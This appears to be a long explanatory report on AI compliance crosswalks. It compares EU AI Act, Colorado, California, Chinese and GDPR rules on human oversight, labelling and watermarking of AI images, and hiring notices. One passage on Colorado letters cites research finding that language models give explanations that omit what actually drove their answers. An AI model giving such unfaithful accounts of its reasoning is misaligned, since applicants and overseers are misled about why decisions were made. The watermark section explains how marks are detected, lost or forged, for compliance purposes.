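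That leaves 19 rows in which, if the labels are right, a control fully covers a paragraph. None of them involve Article 50, for good reason. For example, the mappers link a control on machine-readable marks to both the provider's duty to mark output and the deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes. Viewers can't read a machine-readable mark, so the control alone would leave the deployer's duty largely unmet.

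### Two links up close

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The Secure Controls Framework labels this paragraph a subset of control AAT-15.2, with the top strength score of 10. The control calls for an organisation to define the criteria for disengaging or deactivating AI that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so.

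Suppose the vendor of the scoring tool writes a two-page procedure under which the head of product may withdraw the tool if its scores start to drift. That procedure carries out the control, but the tool still has no stop button, so a recruiter who sees it rejecting everyone halfway through a batch of applications can't stop it. The mappers chose the functional rationale, which compares results. Here one result is a document and the other is a software feature, so "intersects with" would have been the safer label.

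The label on Article 13(1) is closer to the truth. The paragraph requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The mappers call it equal to control AAT-20.1, which requires the system to be transparent enough for the staff implementing it to easily interpret the output. The control leaves out appropriate use. A recruiter may easily read a score of 62 without knowing that the vendor never tested the tool on applicants for senior posts. The control also has no counterpart to the paragraph's second sentence, which ties the degree of transparency to the other duties of providers and deployers. But the control requires *easy* interpretation, and the Act doesn't. Each has something the other lacks, so these two also intersect.

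Small errors like this lead to larger ones when a reader combines entries in the table. The mappers place Article 13(1), on transparency, and Article 14(1), on human oversight, inside a broader control, AAT-20. They then label Article 15(1), on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, equal to AAT-20. Together, these mappings imply that any system that is accurate, robust and secure is also transparent and open to human oversight, which is false. The mappings fail because AAT-20 includes oversight by competent people, which Article 15(1) does not, and because AAT-20 does not mention transparency.

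Other rows match more closely. Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires oversight to be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Control AAT-22.2 repeats those three conditions almost word for word, so it was probably written with the Act at hand. Copying one law's wording links the control reliably to that law but doesn't help it fit Colorado's. Controls in the Unified Control Framework have the opposite weakness, because they fit many laws by specifying so little.

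### Why an ISO certificate gives no presumption of conformity

Many companies start from two more general documents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. Outside certifiers can check this and issue a certificate. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance organised under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and it offers no certificate. Eisenberg and colleagues consider both useful starting points but too high-level for managing the risks of a particular use. A certificate can show that the vendor has a process for deciding how to test its scoring tool, but Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for the tool itself.

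Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework gives a presumption of conformity, because neither has gone through the EU procedure for harmonised standards. Article 40 of the Act, in the 2024 text that the Secure Controls Framework reproduces, grants the presumption to systems that conform to harmonised standards whose references are in the EU's Official Journal, and only as far as those standards cover the Act's requirements. The Commission requests such a standard, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission assesses it before publishing the reference. Even if ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework matched the Act line by line, a company that followed it would still have to prove its compliance with each requirement.

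The presumption of conformity means that a regulator who doubts a system's compliance has to show what is wrong. This is the presumption's main benefit for the scoring tool, because under the 2024 text providers of hiring systems assess their own conformity with or without it. The presumption matters more for biometric systems, because their providers must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority, if they have not applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission may adopt in their place.

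### One harmonised standard so far

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

One standard, EN 18286:2026, is now available. It describes a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. Accounts of its publication date differ because the text came out in July and the legal reference followed in October. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks new regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal had published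 Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the reference on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. Because the reference is in the Official Journal, the presumption applies to whatever the standard covers.

The gap between the two dates led at least one expert body into error. On 23 July, almost twelve weeks too early, the British standards institution announced in BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided a presumption of conformity.

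The standard's coverage is narrow. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) ties it to Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A vendor can't use it to claim a presumption of conformity for its stop button or its instructions for use. The other standards were still in development in October. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers their providers to a code of practice, and European Parliament Research points out that the code gives no presumption of conformity.

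A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does have a head start. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, one annex maps the European text to ISO/IEC 42001, and another maps it to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The company can look up which of its existing procedures to reuse. It still has to meet the European standard itself, because the annex doesn't give certificate holders a presumption of conformity.

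### How a mapping goes out of date

The framework that Eisenberg and colleagues published in March 2025 scored 13 out of 14 on Colorado's 2024 act, which was then due to take effect in February 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state postponed the start in August 2025 to 30 June 2026. The US Department of Justice joined xAI's lawsuit against the act in April 2026, and SB 26-189 replaced the act the following month, before it had taken effect.

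The repeal also removed the legal value that Colorado had given to the two general documents. Under the 2024 act, deployers could model their risk-management programme on ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. A company that discovered and fixed a violation also had a defence against the Attorney General if it otherwise followed one of them. The state had promised in advance to count a company's use of a framework in its favour, which is close to what companies hope for when they adopt a single framework. Companies that sought an ISO certificate for Colorado's sake have lost that defence.

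Eisenberg and colleagues expected laws to change. They argued that companies could invest in controls early without fear of wasting the effort, since they could refine existing practices as the rules developed. Colorado's new act partly supports this argument. It still requires developers to document their systems for deployers and still gives people notices and an opportunity for human review, so a company that had built controls for documentation and user rights can keep them.

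Their configurations would have to change. Davis Polk explains that under the 2024 act, a person who received an adverse decision had to be told the main reasons, the degree to which AI was involved, and the type and source of the data. The new notice describes the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explains how to ask for more information and what rights the person has. A template written for the old act would therefore have the wrong contents. Colorado's new ADMT law also drops mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, so it no longer requires the controls that a company built for them. Control 42 is in the list because of a provision that never applied to anyone, although a general process for handling incidents is worth having anyway.

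The EU's rules have changed too. The Secure Controls Framework dated its table 27 March 2026, and the amended AI Act entered into force four months later. The amendment added prohibited practices that, according to European Parliament Research, have applied since 2 December. A company that checked its products against the March table would miss them. The maintainers do revise their work. The Secure Controls Framework, for instance, has added a column for the rationale since its 2025 edition. But a company that copied a table into its own software has to notice each new edition and find the rows that changed.

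### How much work does a shared control save?

Supporters and sceptics of unified controls can agree on nearly all of this, but they disagree about how much of the compliance work the laws have in common.

Suppose *n* laws call for the same control. Carrying it out takes *s* tasks that every law shares, plus *p* tasks that are particular to each law. A company that treats the laws separately performs n(s + p) tasks, and a company with one shared control performs s + np. The share of the work that it saves is

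(n − 1)s / n(s + p)

If three laws share ten tasks and each adds two of its own, the company performs 16 tasks instead of 36 and saves 56% of the work. If they share only two tasks and each adds ten, it performs 32 instead of 36 and saves 11%. A crosswalk would show one control linked to three laws in both cases.

Supporters of unified controls can point to access control, where the five default actions in the Unified Control Framework would serve almost any law, so *p* is small. The same is probably true of much documentation. Supporters can also argue that even a loose link helps a company see where to look when a new law arrives, and that a control built to reduce a risk stays useful if the legislature changes its mind, as Colorado's did.

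A sceptic would point to New York's disparate-impact calculation or Colorado's notices, where the law prescribes the contents and *p* is most of the work. Neither the Unified Control Framework nor the Secure Controls Framework counts tasks, so neither table can settle the question for a given control. The sceptic can also object that the detail of the law is often in texts that outsiders struggle to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the harmonised standards for AI are developed.

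The formula also leaves out the harm from a wrong link, which grows with the number of laws that rely on it. If the scoring tool's vendor relies on the row on the stop button, recruiters will have no safe way to halt the tool in any country whose law requires one.

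## Can one label mark AI-generated content for China, the EU and California?

A crosswalk's mistaken links are easier to catch in labelling than in human oversight, because an inspector can open the file and look for the mark. Suppose the image generator makes a photorealistic picture, 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high, of a Hamburg street under two metres of water, in a flood that never happened. China, the EU and California all have rules that cover this picture, and a crosswalk could link them all to one control, "mark AI-generated content". But a file that complies everywhere ends up with four separate marks: a line of visible text, a Chinese metadata field, a signed metadata record and a watermark hidden in the pixels.

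### Visible text in the corner

Of the three, only China requires the generator's maker to put visible text on the image. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that took effect together with the labelling measures, sets out the details. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the text must be at an edge or in a corner, in a clear font, and must include "artificial intelligence" or "AI" as well as "generation" or "synthesis". The label AI生成 ("AI-generated") therefore meets the wording requirement, but "AI" alone does not, although the standard accepts a superscript "AI" on written text.

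The label's characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side. If that side is 1,024 pixels, the minimum is 0.05 × 1,024 = 51.2, which rounds up to 52 pixels. Setting the font size to 52 will probably fall short because most fonts draw characters slightly smaller than their nominal size, so it is safer to measure the drawn text. Because the rule is a proportion, the label still meets it after a website shrinks the picture, but anyone can crop the label off.

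The labelling measures also let a service provide a picture without the visible text if the user asks. The user agreement must then make the user responsible for labelling, and the service must log who received the picture and keep that log for at least six months.

In the EU, Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes to viewers. The European Commission describes deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Hamburg picture qualifies because the street exists. A cartoon dragon wouldn't, so a German magazine could print one without a label, while in China the dragon would need the same 52-pixel label as the flood picture. The Act also doesn't count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A teenager who posts the flood picture as a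 joke therefore doesn't have to disclose that it's AI-generated under Article 50(4), but China's measures require users to declare the AI content they post.

The maker can print one line that helps in both China and the EU, such as "AI生成 / AI-generated". A German publisher would still have to make sure readers notice it by the time they first see the picture, and that it meets accessibility rules. Screen-reading software often misses text drawn into an image, so the publisher should repeat the notice in the picture's text description. The EU also offers deployers an optional icon, but it can't replace the Chinese label, which has to be in words.

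California dropped its visible-label option with SB 1000. The bill's author, Senator Becker, argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, even when it isn't, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). China's policy is the opposite, but SB 1000 doesn't forbid visible labels, so the two laws don't contradict each other.

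### The field named AIGC

China's second mark is in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture. The standard calls for a field with "AIGC" in its name and seven entries in it. The values below for the Hamburg picture are invented.

| Entry | What it holds | Hamburg picture |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it is | 1 |
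| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service | ExampleCo |
| ProduceID | Unique number from the generating service | 8f21c07d |
| ReservedCode1 | Space for the generating service's security data, such as a signature | A signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distributing service | ExampleCo, at first |
| PropagateID | Unique number from the distributing service | 8f21c07d, at first |
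| ReservedCode2 | Space for the distributing service's security data | Empty |

Labels 2 and 3 are mainly for platforms. Under the measures, a platform that finds no AIGC field treats a picture as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it as such, and as suspected if the platform's own checks find traces of AI. The generator first enters itself as the distributor, and a social network that later carries the picture can enter its own name and number.

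Only one copy of this record may remain in the file. Ensuring this takes some care, because image formats can store metadata in several places, and a photo editor may write the same caption to two of them.

Geopolitechs' translation shows that the standard permits a watermark as an additional hidden label but doesn't require one. A company could therefore meet China's labeling requirements with only visible text and the AIGC field, even though a screenshot wouldn't contain the field.

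### Signed metadata for the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act separately requires the provider to mark the system's output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The provider's technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This duty applies whether or not a picture could deceive anyone, so the dragon needs a machine-readable mark too.

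The Act names no technique. The nearest thing to a specification is a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The code concludes that no single technique currently meets all four tests for most content, especially content that can spread online. Companies that sign it therefore commit to marking images with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They may later switch to another technique, even a single one, if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well.

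The Code doesn't prescribe a metadata format. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, interprets its passage on richer provenance information as a reference to C2PA, among other formats. C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. It works in four steps:

1. The generator writes statements about the picture, such as "created by a trained AI model", the name of the system and the time.
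2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
3. It puts the statements and the hash into a record called a manifest and signs it with a private key. A certificate links the key to the company.
4. Anyone who checks the picture recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted ones.

If a forger changes "created by a trained AI model" to "taken with a camera", the signature no longer matches. But if the forger deletes the whole manifest, the checker finds nothing, as it does with most genuine photographs.

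The hash normally covers everything in the file except the manifest, so the generator has to write China's AIGC field before signing. If it signs first, adding the field changes the file and the checker reports tampering. The same thing happens when a Chinese platform later fills in its name as distributor. The platform could avoid this by adding a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, which is how C2PA handles edits.

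About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies (European Commission, 2026). Signatories to the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Google already combines the two layers. Massin (2026) describes the company's work on C2PA and on its own watermark, SynthID.

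Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show, because the authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it, while other companies must prove that their own methods are adequate. The Commission describes the Code as a route to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance", but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. It covered only Article 50(2), so deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

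### A watermark in the pixels

A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. In one classic design, the maker uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to every pixel at random, then brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels by one level on a scale from 0 to 255. Viewers are unlikely to notice a change that small. To find the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the pixel's sign and takes the mean. The mean is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the products nearly cancel out.

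How clearly the mark stands out depends on the number of pixels, *N*. If brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the typical chance error in the mean is

50 / √N

The Hamburg picture has 1,572,864 pixels, so the error is about 0.04 and the mark's score, measured in multiples of that error, is 25. A detector that reports a mark only when the score is above 6 would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a billion. If a website recompresses the picture and halves the pattern's strength, the score is still 12.5. If someone posts only a crop of 256 by 256 pixels, the score falls to about 5 and the detector will usually miss the mark.

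Moving the pattern hurts detection more than weakening it. If the picture shifts by a single pixel, every sign lines up with the wrong pixel, and the score falls to about zero even though the pattern is intact, so the detector has to try many positions and sizes. Newer watermarks, including SynthID, use trained neural networks to write and read patterns that tolerate such changes better.

A watermark that has to carry information is more fragile. Suppose the maker puts a 64-bit serial number in the watermark and divides the pixels equally among the bits. Each bit then has 24,576 pixels and a score of about 3, so roughly one picture in twenty would have at least one wrong bit before anyone edited it. Designers add error-correcting codes, but those also use up capacity. It therefore makes sense to put a short number in the watermark and the full details in the signed metadata.

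### What survives a screenshot

The main argument for using several marks is that they fail in different ways. The table shows what to expect of each mark, based on how it works.

| What happens to the picture | Visible text | AIGC field | C2PA manifest | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Stays if it is in the frame | Lost | Lost | Often readable |
| Recompression by a website | Stays | Lost unless the software copies it | Lost, or no longer matches the file | Usually readable if the compression is mild |
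| Cropping off the labelled edge | Lost | Depends on the software | Lost, or no longer matches the file | Weaker |
| Another AI model redraws the picture | Can disappear | Lost | Lost unless the new tool keeps it | Often lost |

The Code commits signatories to marks that withstand ordinary processing, including screenshots, recompression, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it. A forger could, for example, copy a generator's watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, however, and it lets signatories test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two signatories can therefore both report robust watermarks after running different tests.

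In his statement on SB 1000, Senator Becker said that some ways of marking content could not yet withstand file compression, added noise or conversion to another file type. The Code lists all three as ordinary processing. Becker was arguing for his own bill and did not name the methods, so his remark doesn't show that the best watermarks fail. It does suggest that a company should test the watermark it has bought rather than rely on the supplier's description.

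Platforms cause many of the losses, which California will soon restrict. From 1 January 2027, *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) will require social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. They must also let users inspect this data and, as far as technically feasible, not knowingly strip it out. Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host a system that leaves out California's hidden disclosure. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to offer a similar disclosure for genuine recordings.

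C2PA is a strong candidate for this protection. The AIGC field is a less clear case, because it comes from a national standards body but few services outside China use it. If a company relied on the Chinese field alone, American platforms might remove it.

### What California wants in the hidden disclosure

SB 1000 requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name and four other details. According to CalMatters' text of the act, the disclosure can contain these details or link to a permanent website that does. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the provider's checking tool, and comply with or be interoperable with widely recognised industry standards. All these requirements apply to the extent technically feasible.

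A C2PA manifest can hold the required contents and fits the clause on standards, but it is not very permanent on its own because free software can delete it in seconds. A watermark is more permanent but can hold little data. If both are used, the manifest can carry the full list and the watermark can carry a number that leads to a web page with the same details. The act allows a link, but a bare number is a weak form of link, so the checking tool should use the number to open the page automatically.

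The maker should generate that number at random. If it contains the user's account number, the maker could be publishing personal information with every picture, and SB 1000 generally bars the checking tool from showing personal information. A random number can also serve as the ProduceID in China's field, so one database entry can supply all the hidden marks.

The act removed the user threshold and also ended the exemption for services that provide only their own television, streaming or film content, as Morrison Foerster notes. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider whose generator leaves out the version number for 30 days could owe $150,000.

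Edits need their own rule. California exempts a list of "minor modifications", including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes of colour or file format. If a user asks the generator to remove a lamp post from a real photo, that change is not on the list, so the output needs a hidden disclosure stating that the system altered it. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage providers to record the type of edit, such as object removal.

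### The finished file

The maker can now produce the Hamburg picture by drawing the visible text, adding the watermark, saving the file, writing the AIGC field and signing the C2PA manifest, in that order. The table compares what the rules require of each part. The EU column gives the Code's measures for providers, except in the first row.

| Part or property | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
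| Visible label | Required on the image | Deployers must disclose deepfakes | Not required |
| AIGC field | Required, one copy | Not required | Not required |
| Signed metadata | Optional | Required | One way to carry the disclosure |
| Watermark | Permitted | Required | Probably needed for permanence |
| Provider's name | Required | Encouraged | Required |
| System's name and version | No entry | Name encouraged, model version optional | Required |
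| Time and date | No entry | Required with the signature | Required |
| Unique identifier | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| AI's role | AI-generated, possibly or suspected | AI-generated or manipulated | Created or altered |
| Public checking tool | Not in the standard | Required | Required |

A hidden manifest with everything on California's list also contains what the Code requires and most of what it encourages. But a company that did only what the Code requires could leave out its own name, the system's version and the identifier. The chairs' claim, published by the California State Senate, that the rules are "aligned" is true of the general design, but an engineer who took it to mean that meeting the Code's requirements is enough could break California's law.

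The AIGC field can't hold all the details California requires, because it has no entry for a version or a time. But one file can hold all four marks, so a single mechanism can satisfy all three laws. Every picture in Europe and America would then carry a Chinese label, unless the company maintains regional versions.

The rules come close to contradicting each other at two points. The first is when a user uploads a picture that already has an AIGC field and asks the generator to change it. Signatories to the Code commit to making best efforts to keep existing metadata marks, but the Chinese standard allows only one copy of the record, so the generator can't keep the old record and add its own. The Code's exception for replacements needed to keep the information accurate should cover this. The generator can update the single AIGC record and refer to the earlier version in the C2PA manifest,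 without copying the old record into it.

The second depends on how a Chinese regulator reads the rule on copies. The standard defines a hidden label broadly enough to include the C2PA manifest, so a strict regulator could count the manifest as a forbidden second label. China would then prohibit something the Code requires for images. This reading is unlikely because the rule directly follows the one that prescribes the AIGC format, and a C2PA manifest isn't a copy of that record, but a company with a large Chinese business should still ask the regulator.

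### Video, audio and text

The overlap is smaller for other kinds of content. For video, China requires the visible text on the opening frame, at the same 5% height, for at least two seconds at normal speed. For audio, it accepts either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few German listeners would recognise that rhythm as a disclosure, so an audio deepfake meant for both China and Germany needs the spoken notice, in a language its listeners understand.

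Text is the hardest to mark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code relies on a watermark alone, usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and exempts very short passages. Even for passages above 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), Bontcheva and colleagues accept that detection may be less reliable and let companies restrict the detector to verified experts. China requires a visible notice at the beginning, end or middle of the text, and SB 1000's hidden disclosure doesn't cover text.

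### One tool for checking the marks

The EU and California both expect providers to let people check whether a picture came from their system, and one website could serve both. California requires the tool to be free, accept either an upload or a web address, and let people run checks without visiting the site. The provider must also collect feedback on how well the tool works. Providers can use another company's tool if it meets the same conditions and users can easily reach it through the generator's interface.

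Under the Code, the detector's results must also show, where feasible, whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another technique. Users must be able to download a signed copy of the result, and the interface must be accessible to people with disabilities. Providers with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge authorities, journalists or researchers. California has no such exception, so a small company with one tool for both the EU and California can't charge these fees.

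The two sets of rules differ most on personal information. Under the Code, the results must include any additional information found in the metadata or watermark, subject to EU privacy law. California lets the tool show personal information only if the person has expressly agreed after a specified notice. If an illustrator asked the generator to put her name in the metadata, a tool that displayed everything it found would break California's rule unless she had received that notice and agreed. The maker can avoid the problem by leaving names out of the file, or by giving everyone the Californian notice and getting their agreement before adding them.

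A person who finds the Hamburg picture online won't know which company's detector to try. The Code therefore gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors. They can support a common method for sending queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable mark to the picture that points to the right detector, join a shared tool, or use another equally effective solution. If they add a mark, the Code requires that it not weaken the watermarks already in the file.

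## Can one notice tell people what every law says they must be told?

A picture can carry several marks at once because they stay in the file until someone looks for them, but a notice about a hiring decision has to reach a particular person by a particular time, and the laws differ on who sends it. Suppose an employer uses the same scoring tool in Los Angeles, Denver and Berlin, and rejects one applicant in each city for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer interviews only people who score at least 60 out of 100, and no recruiter reads the other applications, so the tool falls under the ADMT rules in California and Colorado and under GDPR Article 22 in Berlin.

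### Los Angeles: a long notice before the score

California's text is final. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved it on 22 September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The employer must give the pre-use notice no later than when it collects the personal information the tool will process. For an online application, that means before the applicant uploads a CV.

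According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice must explain which categories of personal information affect the score, how the employer uses the score, whether the employer considers anything else, and what part people play. It must also describe the rights to opt out and to get information about the tool, the process for people who opt out, and the ban on retaliation. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* points out that the employer can combine all this with the notice that California's privacy law already requires when a business collects data.

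An employer does not have to offer the opt-out in hiring if the tool serves solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination, but the notice must name this exception. If the vendor updates the tool to lower the scores of applicants who seem likely to leave within a year, the employer would probably lose the exception, because that likelihood has little to do with ability to do the job. The employer would then have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and its notice would be wrong until someone rewrote it.

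A rejected applicant gets an explanation only if she asks for one. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers the tool's purpose, how the tool processed her information, the output, the outcome, and how the employer will use the output in future decisions. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the final regulations dropped the tool's logic from the pre-use notice but kept it in this explanation. The employer has 45 days to send the explanation.

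### Denver: a short notice, then a letter

In Colorado, an employer can give notice before using the tool through a prominent public statement on its careers page. Most of the information comes in a plain-language disclosure, due within 30 days of the rejection, that covers the decision, the tool's role and the applicant's rights.

The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, adds a good deal to that. The central part of an invented letter that follows it might read:

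> We did not select you for an interview for the post of payroll clerk. An automated system scored your application 41 out of 100. We reject applications below 60 automatically, and nobody on our staff read yours. Your score was low mainly because you have only eight months of payroll experience. The system also inferred from your four jobs in five years that you would probably leave within a year.

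Nearly every sentence in the letter is there to meet a separate rule in the draft. The employer must give the principal reasons specifically, and a reference to its internal standards is not enough. If a reason was an inference, the letter must identify it and the personal data behind it. If a score was a reason, the letter must give the applicant her actual score. The letter must also describe any human reviewers' role and disclose any factor that led to automatic denial.

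An employer that has both an email address and a postal address for the applicant must generally deliver the notice by two methods, though one is enough if a second isn't feasible. Printed letters must be in at least 12-point type.

The draft also provides that an employer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. For a simple additive score this is easy. Say that a typical applicant gets 62, and the tool subtracts 14 for short experience and 9 for the predicted departure, then adds 2 for a software certificate:

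62 − 14 − 9 + 2 = 41

The two deductions are the reasons in the letter. A tool that asks a language model to read the CV and produce a number has no such deductions to report. The model can write an explanation, but it may be wrong. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports that when cues in the prompt pushed models towards wrong answers, the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues. An employer that pasted such an explanation into its letters could give every applicant a specific, fluent and false reason.

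### Which draft counts?

In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revision of the August text by 23 September, and it came on 6 October. The rules were still proposals at the public hearing on 26 October, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The act requires the Attorney General to adopt final rules before 1 January 2027.

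The October draft renumbered the rules. The duty to name data sources moved from Rule 6.6 in the August version to Rule 7.6, and the rule that lets applicants request their score moved from 7.3 to 8.3. Rule 6.1 now covers when a tool materially influences a decision, according to Crenshaw, who wrote to the state for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. A crosswalk that still links "adverse-outcome letter" to Rule 6 therefore points to the wrong subject. The employer should also check the August rules on delivery, reasons and scores against the final text before it approves a template.

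### Berlin: four articles with different readers

Four provisions of the AI Act deal with telling people about AI systems, and a crosswalk could easily file them all under "transparency".

Article 13 requires the vendor to give the employer instructions for use that cover, among other things, the tool's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. The applicant does not need to see them.

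Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants that a high-risk system is used on them, but does not specify when. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act but is not binding, adds that the employer should mention the tool's purpose, the type of decisions and the right to an explanation.

If a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful, Article 86 gives her the right to ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It sets no deadline for the reply and applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

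Article 50(1) covers AI systems that converse with people, so it doesn't apply to a tool that only scores CVs. If the vendor adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it must design the chatbot so that people learn, by the first exchange at the latest, that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Only Article 50(1) applies so far. The employer's duty under Article 26(11) and the vendor's under Article 13 begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is unlikely to help applicants before then, because it depends on the same list of high-risk uses.

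The Berlin applicant still has rights today under the GDPR. When the employer collects her data for a solely automated decision like this one, it must give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. She can ask for that information again later. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the response to such a request must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

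### What the employer can merge

| Rule | Who tells whom | When | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, pre-use notice | Employer to every applicant | At or before collecting the data | How the tool works and what rights people have |
| California, access right | Employer to an applicant who asks | Within 45 days | Logic, output, outcome and future use |
| Colorado, notice before use | Employer to the public or to applicants | Before the tool influences a decision | That the employer uses the tool, and how to learn more |
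| Colorado, adverse-outcome disclosure | Employer to a rejected applicant | Within 30 days of the decision | Decision, tool's role and rights; reasons and score in the August draft |
| GDPR, information on automated decisions | Employer to every applicant | When it collects the data, and on request | Logic and likely consequences |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Vendor to employer | With the product | Instructions for use |
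| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Employer to every applicant | No set time | That it uses a high-risk system on them |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Vendor, through the chatbot's design, to its users | By the first exchange | That they are talking to a machine |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Employer to an affected person who asks | After the decision, with no set deadline | Tool's role and main elements of the decision |

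One document can't meet both states' requirements. California's notice is due before the applicant hands over her data, and Colorado's letter contains her score of 41, which doesn't exist until the tool has processed that data.

The notices due before scoring combine fairly well. A Californian notice on the application page, with instructions for getting more information, should also meet Colorado's lighter requirement, and one more sentence would cover Article 26(11). The employer would also have to add information about the logic, because the GDPR requires it up front and California dropped that requirement.

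The explanations due after the decision overlap even more. A letter based on the August model gives the tool's role and the main reasons for the rejection, which is most of what Article 86 requires, and the employer sends it without the applicant having to ask. The same letter sent to an applicant in Los Angeles would lack the information about future use, and the employer would still have to answer an access request. But staff could draft all three replies from one record of the applicant's score, the factors behind it and the cut-off.

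The vendor can also reuse its own paperwork. Colorado requires developers to tell employers about a tool's intended and harmful uses, its training data, its limitations, and how to monitor and review its output. Much of this already belongs in the Article 13 instructions, so a single manual with some extra pages could serve both laws. The employer needs that information from the vendor to explain a score to an applicant.

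Colorado's August draft rule also lets employers combine some notices. If the employer bought a background report on the applicant, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may already require an adverse action notice. The employer can add Colorado's information about the tool and the applicant's rights to that notice and send one letter within the 30 days. For most other federal, state and local laws, the draft accepts the other notice only if it also meets Colorado's own requirements, so the employer can send one notice but avoids little drafting.

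Crenshaw had asked for more than this in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, a letter on the August draft. He proposed that Colorado give a safe harbour or a presumption of compliance to businesses that comply with California's ADMT regulations or GDPR Article 22. That rule would have solved much of the employer's problem, but it would also have let a Californian pre-use notice replace an explanation that the Denver applicant is supposed to receive without asking.

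### A right that exists in one place only

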